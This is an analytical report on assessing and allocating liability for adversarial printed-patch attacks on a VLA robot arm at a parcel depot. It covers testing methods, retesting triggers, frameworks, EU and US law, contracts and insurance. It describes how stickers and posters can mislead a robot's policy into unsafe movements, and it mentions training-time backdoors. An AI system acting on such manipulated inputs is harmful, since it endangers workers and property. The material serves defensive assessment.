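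Yuan and Zhang report 99.3% consistency, but this overstates the agreement. The figure compares two averages, so an overestimate in one group of views can cancel an underestimate in another. Agreement is good within 3 metres, but beyond that AdvScene overestimated the attack's success rate by 15 to 17 percentage points. Steep angles are not reliable protection, since the printed patches worked about two thirds of the time at more than 45 degrees and between 1 and 3 metres (fourth row).

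Both cameras at the depot are probably within the range where AdvScene works well, so an assessor could use it to choose which positions on the belt frame to test physically. The assessor would need to adapt it somewhat, because AdvScene moves the camera around a fixed patch, whereas the depot has a fixed overhead camera and many possible places for a sticker. AdvScene also leaves out motion blur and changes in lighting. It doesn't run a robot, so it can't show whether the arm would recover from an error and can't replace the trials that count unsafe movements.

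Simulators that include the robot's movement can predict ordinary performance well. *RoboWorld* (2026) describes one that learns from data how scenes change. Its scores for eight policies had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard based on real robots. The comparison did not test behaviour under attack, however, and a simulator that ranks policies correctly in normal work can still render a printed pattern too poorly for an attack to succeed.

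An assessor can also use physical trials to correct a simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) describes a way to do this, in which the assessor runs many scenes in simulation and a random sample of them on the real robot too:

estimated real rate = average simulated rate + average of (real − simulated) in the sample

Suppose the simulated arm fails in 20% of 2,000 scenes. In 100 scenes run both in simulation and on the real arm, the real arm fails 32 times and the simulated one 22 times. Adding this difference of 10 percentage points to the 20% gives the real arm's estimated failure rate, 30%. The 100 scenes have to be chosen at random, because choosing easy ones would make the correction too small.

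According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this kind of correction saves at most a quarter of the physical trials when simulated and real results agree closely from scene to scene, and none when they are unrelated. For the depot, simulation is therefore most useful for finding bad cases. *Physical AI* describes software that searches simulated disturbances for failures, but the search doesn't measure how often those failures would happen. The assessor should reproduce the worst failures on the real arm.

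### When to test again

A test result applies only to the robot as it was when tested. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for keeping robots under control, measures safety after upgrades and validity at a new site separately. This is because a system that passes in one version or place may fail silently in another.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version, further training or compression | Everything, including redesigned patches |
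| Camera moved, replaced or given new settings | Everything |
| New task, gripper or type of parcel | All conditions for the new work |
| New lamps or newly visible surfaces | Clean, random-patch and attack conditions |
| Defence updated or its alarm threshold changed | Clean scene and redesigned patches |
| Stronger attack published | Attack conditions, with new patches |
| Suspected attack or unexplained rise in failures | Conditions that resemble the incident |
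| Robot moved to another site | Everything, after a new threat model |

After a seemingly trivial change, such as a security update to the robot's computer, 59 trials with no unsafe movement would give a 95% confidence upper bound of 5% on the rate of unsafe movement. That is enough to catch a serious mistake but not to re-establish the original claim.

A robot that keeps learning at the site has no fixed version to test. Eide and Holt point out that such a robot may be a different system after a month of work, and they would limit robots of this kind to lower levels of autonomy. The depot can avoid the problem by freezing the model between tests and accepting updates only as numbered releases.

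### What the assessor should disclose

The written report should give the agreed claim, the versions and settings, and the number of trials and events in each condition, including aborted trials. It should record every retry and every time a person helped the robot. It should also state who made the patches, what access they had, whether the patches worked on the undefended model, and who paid for the test. Patch images should go in a restricted annex.

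Robot evaluations often omit confidence intervals and the number of trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that RoboArena reports neither, though it compares policies across seven institutions in thousands of runs. A deployer who receives such a report can't calculate the bounds above and should ask for the counts.

The assessor should also list what the test did not cover. Gong and colleagues divide the risks to these robots into four layers: the model, the robot's own systems, the surrounding software and suppliers, and the wider effects on society. A patch test covers a small part of the first two layers. For example, it would probably miss a backdoor planted in the model during training, because the backdoor activates only when the right trigger is present.

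### What existing frameworks cover

No existing framework includes this whole test. Vassilev and colleagues cover printed attacks and insist that tests include redesigned ones, but their guide is voluntary and sets no level of acceptable risk. They write that it "deliberately leaves aside" how organisations should decide whether to use a system given these attacks.

The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. One entry, reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Environment Access*, covers attackers who influence a model through the place where it collects its data. Another, in MITRE D3FEND's *Physical Countermeasures*, includes patterns on stickers and T-shirts, decoys, laser pointers and light bulbs. The entries are a useful checklist for a threat model, but they contain no test method or pass mark.

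UL 3300 is a product-safety standard for service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots, so it isn't meant for an industrial arm like the depot's. Even for a robot it does cover, a product certificate can't account for the posters on a particular wall.

Eide and Holt's ARC proposal comes closest to judging a site. Each authorisation covers one robot, one type of task and one place, and lapses if performance drops. For one level of autonomy in a care home, they suggest at least 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. If interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the permitted rate would still pass a 400-hour test about 41% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours with no interventions. Eide and Holt acknowledge that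 their thresholds are not based on data.

Supervised hours also contain no attacks unless someone stages them, and ARC doesn't require an adversarial test.

| Framework | Useful for | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues (NIST) | Types of attack; the case for redesigned patches | Acceptable risk; a procedure for a robot at a site |
| MITRE ATLAS | Checklist of physical attacks | Test method; pass marks |
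| UL 3300 | Product safety of service robots | Industrial arms; the site |
| Eide and Holt (ARC) | Tying approval to a robot, task and site; suspending it | Attack tests; a finished scoring method |
| Qin and colleagues | Upgrades, human override, completeness of logs | Printed patches as a separate test |

### Who should do the testing

The integrator's own engineers know the robot best, already have the model and can repeat a test the day after an update, but they also have a reason not to find faults. Vassilev and colleagues write that those who propose a defence should try to break it, but that this is difficult and slow, so evaluations are often less rigorous and many defences soon fail against new attacks. Their point is about researchers, but an integrator with a delivery date probably has even less patience.

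An outside laboratory has less stake in the result, but it can test only what it receives. If the integrator withholds the model's parameters, the laboratory can't properly redesign its adversarial patches to get past the defence, and its test may be weaker than an internal one. A laboratory is also less independent if most of its work comes from one integrator. There appears to be no study comparing how many weaknesses internal and independent auditors find in robots, so the case for independence rests on incentives and on experience in other fields.

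Under ARC, an independent body would certify the robot's abilities, while the site operator and a named person would authorise its use. The operator would therefore be judging its own site, often after paying for the robot. Eide and Holt also leave open who would accredit the independent body. Their company, Wybe Labs, wrote two of the scheme's three layers.

For the depot, the integrator can reasonably run the clean, clutter and random-patch conditions after each update. An outside laboratory should run the attack conditions before the arm enters service and after any major change. The deployer, not the integrator, should hire the laboratory, choose the claim and receive the raw counts. The purchase contract has to require the integrator to give the laboratory the model under a confidentiality agreement. The deployer will have much less bargaining power once the arm is installed.

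## Legal duties, liability and insurance

The purchase contract can settle which company ultimately pays for the harm a patch causes, but it can't cancel each company's duties under legislation or an injured person's right to claim. In the European Union (EU), the main laws are the Cyber Resilience Act, the revised Product Liability Directive and the Machinery Regulation. The directive and the Machinery Regulation both start to apply between early December 2026 and late January 2027, so a robot bought in November 2026 and an identical one bought in February 2027 can come under different rules.

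| Date | EU law | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers' duty to report attacks |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive | New liability rules for products placed on the market from that day |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | New safety requirements for machines |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Most other duties |
| 2 August 2028 | Machinery Regulation, as amended | Latest date for added requirements on high-risk AI |

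### What a robot has to withstand

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery* (2023) sets the safety requirements a manufacturer must meet before selling a machine or putting it into service in the EU. On 20 January 2027 it replaces a 2006 directive, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French occupational-risk body.

A bare robot arm can't do a specific job, so it usually counts as "partly completed machinery". The integrator that joins it to a gripper, a belt and a fence is normally the manufacturer of the complete machine. A deployer that builds its own installation is a manufacturer too.

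A deployer can also take on that role without meaning to. This happens if it changes a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change raises the risk enough to require new protective devices tied into the safety controls. Replacing one side of the depot's fence with a laser scanner probably qualifies, but installing a new version of the VLA probably doesn't, as long as the existing safeguards are still enough.

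The regulation's requirement on "protection against corruption" is poorly suited to patch attacks. The manufacturer must protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. A sticker on the belt frame doesn't change the software. The camera's picture is also an accurate record of the belt, although a lawyer could argue that the pattern corrupts the camera's data. In a cell where a fence and a safety controller protect people, the images the policy uses aren't safety-critical either.

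The requirement for control systems fits these attacks much better. These systems must withstand outside interference, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could make the machine dangerous. The requirement applies even if the attacker never touches the software. As with the ISO standard, a manufacturer can hardly claim that printed patches are unforeseeable.

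The duty covers only hazards, which the regulation defines as potential sources of injury or damage to health, so it doesn't cover a patch that only sends parcels to the wrong bin. The duty also depends on the circumstances, and a fenced arm needs less protection than one at an open counter. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement in full, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. No published defence makes a VLA immune to patches, so the most plausible way to comply is to make sure that the robot can't hurt anyone even if a patch misleads its policy.

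Some machines must also keep a five-year log of interventions and versions of safety software, and machines with self-evolving behaviour must keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. These records serve only to show a national authority that the machine complies, so a deployer who wants them after an accident needs a contractual right to them.

### The AI Act's rule on adversarial examples

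Article 15 of the EU's AI Act addresses patches more directly than any other provision. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their outputs, and its list of attacks includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". In July 2026, however, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for AI in listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

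Under the same amendment, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP notes that their effect will depend on how the Commission writes them. Until those requirements apply, manufacturers of industrial robots are subject only to the general requirement on malicious attempts.

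The new requirements may never apply to a VLA like the depot's. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component or is itself the regulated product, and if the product also needs an outside conformity assessment. The amending regulation explains that AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or efficiency doesn't fulfil a safety function, and sorting parcels is automation. However, the definition of a safety component also covers anything whose failure endangers people or property, and a misled arm can break parcels. Even so, most such robots would probably not be high-risk, because the Machinery Regulation requires an outside assessment mainly for machine learning that performs safety functions.

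An integrator who follows good practice and keeps the policy out of every safety function will therefore probably also avoid the duty to resist adversarial examples. That is defensible for injuries, which the safety functions should prevent, but less defensible when a pharmacy robot hands over the wrong medicine.

### Does a patch count as an exploited vulnerability?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software meant to connect to a device or network, which includes most learned robots. A manufacturer must report any "actively exploited vulnerability" it learns of. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

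The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty continues after the manufacturer stops supporting a product, and that a customer's complaint can start the reporting period. If the depot phones about a suspicious sticker, the integrator could therefore have 24 hours to report it.

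Read literally, the Act treats a patch attack as active exploitation of a vulnerability. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. Active exploitation requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability in a system without the owner's permission. A VLA that drops parcels whenever a certain pattern is in view has a susceptibility, and the person who put up the pattern had no permission. The EU's definition of a cyber threat is broad enough to include the attack, since it covers any action that could disrupt an information system or harm its users.

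The literal reading seems stronger than the objections to it, because the Act's binding definition doesn't require access or novelty. The main objection is that the recitals describe exploitation as a "security breach" and give weak authentication as an example, while someone who puts up a sticker gains no access to software or data. A manufacturer could also argue that many VLAs share this weakness, so the authorities would learn little from a report. The case for the literal reading is strongest when staff have kept the sticker and a test shows that it works.

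A laboratory demonstration doesn't trigger the duty, because the recitals exempt good-faith testing. A new poster that confuses the robot by accident doesn't trigger it either. In doubtful cases the manufacturer should report, since the fine for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The deployer has no reporting duty under this Act, but anyone may report voluntarily. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, plans to add voluntary reporting to its platform later, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A parcel company may have a separate duty under the EU's NIS2 Directive, which requires postal and courier services of at least medium size to report significant incidents, such as severe disruptions to their services. A patch that stopped the depot for days might qualify, but a single broken parcel wouldn't.

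### When a robot is defective

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for damage that a defective product causes, even if they were not negligent. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction changed the date from 9 December, which some summaries still give.

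Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third had published draft bills by June. A directive doesn't by itself create obligations between private parties, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person may have to rely on the older national rules, which courts should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

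**Defect and cybersecurity.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider factors including foreseeable use and safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements, so the Machinery Regulation's rule on malicious attempts can affect a damages claim. A manufacturer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can restrict this defence. The defence is weak for a known kind of patch attack, because the flaw was discoverable even if nobody can fully fix it.

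The directive treats software as a product, and *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (Pliauskaite, 2024) lists AI systems as covered software. A company that sells a VLA can therefore be liable as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but an integrator who builds it into a commercial robot is liable for defects in the robot. Whether an open-weight model is exempt depends on its licence and on how the supplier makes money from it.

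**Evidence.** Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If a robot was misled, that evidence could include the risk assessment, the patch tests and the recorded pictures.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the new rules include rebuttable presumptions, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive*. A court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds evidence it was ordered to disclose, the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or the product malfunctions obviously in ordinary use. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect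 or link is likely.

**Acts of third parties.** A manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the injured person because someone else's act contributed to the damage. The directive's recitals give the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. But the manufacturer is liable only if the robot was defective. If the robot was as safe as people could expect, the attacker alone is responsible.

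**Property.** The directive covers "damage caused to natural persons" (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*, 2024), so a company can't use it to claim for its goods. Individuals can't claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes either, an exclusion already in the 2022 proposal (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*). A self-employed photographer could claim for a camera also used on family holidays, but not for one used only for work.

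### The position in the United States

American product liability is mostly state law. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably unsafe. Other states, at least for some products, apply a test of whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. An injured person who argues that a VLA should have resisted a patch would normally have to identify a defence that was practical when the integrator sold the robot. It is much easier to prove that a conventional speed limit or guard was a reasonable alternative.

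Courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app could proceed. The question matters less for software inside a robot, because the robot is plainly a product.

Negligence requires a failure to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a comparison. Failing to take a precaution is careless if:

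B < P × L

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. If a precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, the right side is the expected loss it would prevent.

Comparing camera pictures at the start of each shift costs the depot about $1,800 a year, at five minutes a shift, two shifts a day and $30 an hour. The earlier middle estimate of the sticker's cost, about 77 cents per shift, comes to $560 a year. Finding a sticker after one shift instead of ten would save about $500 of that, so the check isn't worth its cost for the parcels alone. On the high estimate, it would save about $100,000. If the check also removed a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $2 million injury, that would add $2,000 to the expected yearly savings and justify the check even on the middle estimate. The probabilities are still guesses, so the formula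 can't settle whether the check is worthwhile, but it shows why a possible injury matters so much more than broken parcels.

A stranger's crime can relieve a defendant of liability, but usually not if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. How specific the risk has to be is open to argument. A judge might ask whether the depot could foresee a computed patch, or only that someone would interfere with the robot. Past incidents with traffic cones and blocked delivery robots support the broader version.

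Courts have also protected manufacturers from liability for other people's tampering. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a federal court in New York rejected claims against the manufacturer of Tylenol and the shop that sold it after someone put cyanide in the capsules and a person who took them died. The packaging had several tamper-resistant features. An integrator that had used the best practical defences could make a similar argument, but the case would be less helpful if the integrator had used none.

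Workers' compensation pays injured employees' medical costs and part of their lost wages whether or not anyone was at fault. In exchange, employees generally can't sue their employer for an accident, though they can sue the companies that made the machine.

The Occupational Safety and Health Act also has a "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce it, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) must show that a feasible fix existed. OSHA's specific rules on machine guarding and maintenance take precedence over the clause where they apply. OSHA might struggle to show that industry recognises patches as a hazard, but it would have no trouble showing this for a robot that moves unexpectedly while someone is inside its fence. Employers must report a work-related death to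 OSHA within eight hours and a work-related hospital admission within 24 hours.

### A visitor's patch and an injured technician

Suppose the integrator delivers the depot's installation in February 2027. A visitor on a tour leaves a printed sheet on a cabinet beside the belt, where the overhead camera can see it. The next morning a technician opens the gate, switches the arm to test mode and steps inside. The arm should move slowly in this mode, but only the policy limits its speed. The sheet misleads the policy, which swings the arm round at full speed. The arm breaks the technician's wrist and throws a parcel against the fence, destroying the laptop inside the parcel. The technician's losses come to 400,000 euros or dollars, and the laptop cost 1,000.

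The visitor is liable for both losses under either system and may face prosecution. But the police may never identify the visitor, or the visitor may be unable to pay 400,000.

The technician's best claim is against the integrator. In the EU, the technician can ask the court to order disclosure of the risk assessment, which would show that no safety function enforced the speed limit. If the lack of that function breaches a requirement of the Machinery Regulation, the court presumes a defect. The integrator can't reduce the award by blaming the visitor, so it owes the full €400,000 and has to pursue the visitor separately.

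Neither claim depends on whether a VLA should resist patches. An ordinary software error could have caused the same swing, and a safety-rated speed limit should have contained it either way. The technician's lawyer should therefore lead with the missing speed limit and argue the model's weakness second.

In the United States, the missing limit is also strong evidence of a design defect, but the visitor's crime may reduce what the technician recovers. If damages are $400,000, a jury might assign 50% of the fault to the visitor, 30% to the integrator and 20% to the depot. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the integrator would owe $120,000. In a state with full joint liability, it may owe all $400,000. States differ on whether juries can assign shares to deliberate wrongdoers and to employers that the technician can't sue. The workers' compensation insurer can usually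 recover from the technician's award what it has already paid.

If an online shop in the EU was sending the laptop to a private customer, the shop usually bears the loss until the parcel arrives. The shop cannot claim under the directive because it is a company. A private person posting their own laptop can claim, unless they used it only for work. In the United States, even a company can generally sue the integrator, because the laptop is separate from the defective product.

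A claim against the depot's operator is simpler but may recover little. Carriers are often liable for damaged goods without proof of fault, but only up to a limit. For international road transport in Europe, the CMR convention generally sets the limit at 8.33 special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies) per kilogram, which is under $25 for a two-kilogram parcel. Large American parcel companies commonly limit their liability to $100 unless the sender declares a higher value.

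| Defendant | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Visitor | Liable for both losses, if found | Liable for both losses, if found |
| Depot's operator | Accident insurance usually pays the technician; many countries restrict suits against employers; limited liability for the laptop | Workers' compensation pays the technician; possible OSHA penalty; limited liability for the laptop |
| Integrator | Strict liability for the injury; covers the laptop only if a private person can claim | Design defect and negligence, for both losses |
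| Robot maker | Liable if the arm itself was defective; has a defence if the fault lies in the integrator's design | Liable if the arm was defective or the maker took a substantial part in the faulty integration |
| Model supplier | Liable for a defective commercial model; non-commercial open-source software exempt | Uncertain; depends on whether the model is a product and was itself defective |

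The robot maker has a good defence if the arm offered a safety-rated speed limit that the integrator left switched off. The model supplier's position depends partly on its instructions. A warning that the model must not be the only protection for people would help it defend claims by both the technician and the integrator. A licence term disclaiming all liability would not bind the technician, who never agreed to it.

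### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Much of the case for holding makers liable rests on this argument. The integrator and the model supplier can inspect and retrain the model, while the depot can do neither. If hardening a VLA costs $500,000 and 200 sites use it, each site's share is $2,500, and no single deployer could get the same protection for that price. Makers also know the failure rates, which they may prefer not to publish, and liability gives them a reason to reduce those rates.

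Fairness is another argument for liability. A company that profits from selling robots with a known weakness should pay when the weakness hurts someone, even if no complete fix exists. If those payments make the robot too expensive to sell, its earlier price did not include the cost of the injuries.

One argument for holding deployers liable is that they control the robot's surroundings. A depot operator, for example, decides who walks past the belt, what hangs on the walls and whether anyone compares the camera pictures each morning. If makers had to pay for attacks at every site, their prices would make a careful factory pay for the risks of an open shop counter, and the shop would have less reason to move its robot behind a screen. Small developers facing broad liability could also stop releasing open models, which outside researchers need to find these attacks.

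The two sides disagree mainly about which precautions work, and the answer differs by type of harm. Conventional safety functions, which the integrator chooses and installs, can prevent most injuries. The integrator should therefore pay for injuries unless the deployer has bypassed a safeguard. Spoiled parcels and lost hours depend much more on the site, and no available defence reliably prevents them. It is reasonable for the deployer to bear those losses, as long as the integrator disclosed honest test results before the sale.

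### Contract terms

The companies can adopt this division in a contract between them. The contract can't bind the technician, and the EU directive forbids manufacturers from using a contract to limit their liability to injured people.

**Updates.** The contract should state who responds when researchers publish a stronger attack, how quickly, and who pays for the new tests. From December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years in most cases. But its recitals let a manufacturer and a business customer agree on different terms for a tailor-made product. An integrator may describe the depot's installation as tailor-made, so the deployer should check for a clause that waives free security updates. The deployer also needs the right to delay an update until the arm has passed its tests, although it may have to accept some of the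 risk in the meantime.

The deployer should own, or at least be able to copy, the pictures and other records it would need after an attack. Storage is affordable. If two cameras each save a 20-kilobyte picture at each of the 50 steps in a pick, 8,000 picks a day produce about 16 gigabytes, so a month of pictures fits on a one-terabyte disk. After an incident, both sides should keep the relevant records until the time limit for claims has passed. Under the directive, that limit is generally three years from when the injured person learned of the damage, the defect and who was responsible.

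**Testing rights.** Many software licences ban probing or reverse-engineering a model. The deployer's contract with the integrator should allow a laboratory of the deployer's choice to do both despite any such ban. The integrator must get the same permission from its model supplier, or the supplier's ban may still apply.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The depot's integrator should promise to cover injuries caused by a missing or faulty safety function, even when an attacker triggered the robot's movement. Some standard terms excuse the supplier from liability for "cyberattacks" or criminal acts by third parties. The deployer should delete these terms or limit them to damaged parcels and lost time.

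Standard terms may also contain an indemnity in the other direction, in which the deployer covers the integrator against claims by the deployer's own employees. In many American states, this undoes much of the protection from employee lawsuits that workers' compensation gives the employer. The technician sues the integrator, the integrator recovers the money from the depot, and the depot pays for a claim that the technician couldn't have brought against it directly.

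An indemnity is also useful only if the company that gives it can pay. A start-up that integrates ten robots a year may not be able to pay €400,000, so the contract should require proof of insurance with a suitable limit.

### How the insurance can leave a gap

A patch attack is malicious and acts through a computer, but involves no break-in. Insurance policies often treat computer attacks and physical accidents separately, and a patch attack can be left uncovered by both. The table describes common policy terms, which vary by insurer and country.

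| Policy | What it normally covers | How a patch attack may fall outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Data loss, recovery costs and lost income after a security failure | No unauthorised access; injury and physical damage often excluded |
| General liability | Injury to outsiders and damage to their property | Employees and goods in the insured's care usually excluded |
| Workers' compensation | Injured employees | Broken goods and lost income not covered |
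| Property | Physical damage to the deployer's own equipment, and lost income that follows | Cyber exclusion; no payment for a stoppage without damage |
| Cargo or warehouse liability | Customers' goods | Cyber exclusion; limits per parcel |
| Integrator's product liability | Injury and damage caused by its installations | AI or cyber exclusion; cost of repairing the robot itself |

The insurance gap is clearest when the patch only stops the work, for example by freezing the arm for three days without breaking anything. The property policy may not pay because there was no physical damage, and the cyber policy may not pay because nobody entered the computer system.

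Definitions can widen the gap. The Lloyd's Market Association's model clause LMA5400, written for property policies, excludes losses from malicious acts that involve the "use of or operation of" a computer system. A property insurer could argue that a patch misuses the robot's computer in this sense, while the cyber insurer argues that the same patch isn't a security failure. If both arguments succeeded, neither policy would cover the deployer's loss.

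Exclusions for AI also make coverage uncertain. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. They concern systems that learn from data and create content or responses. A VLA generates actions in much the same way as a language model generates words, so an insurer might argue that a swing of the robot's arm is a "response". A deployer should ask the insurer to remove any such exclusion or to state in the policy that it doesn't apply to the robot's movements.

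The simplest way to check coverage is to send every insurer the case of the visitor and the technician and ask in writing which losses it would pay. The broker can then ask for an extension that covers deliberate changes to the robot's surroundings, whether or not anyone accesses its software. The extension may not be worth buying for parcels alone, because the earlier middle estimate for ten shifts of spoiled picks was about $7,650, which is less than many companies' deductible. Injuries and long stoppages are better reasons to buy it.

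The deployer may also have to prove that an attack occurred. If a cleaner has thrown the sheet away and the software has overwritten the pictures, the loss looks like an ordinary malfunction. Many property policies exclude damage from faulty design and mechanical breakdown, so the insurer could refuse to pay for the damaged arm even if the policy covers malicious acts.
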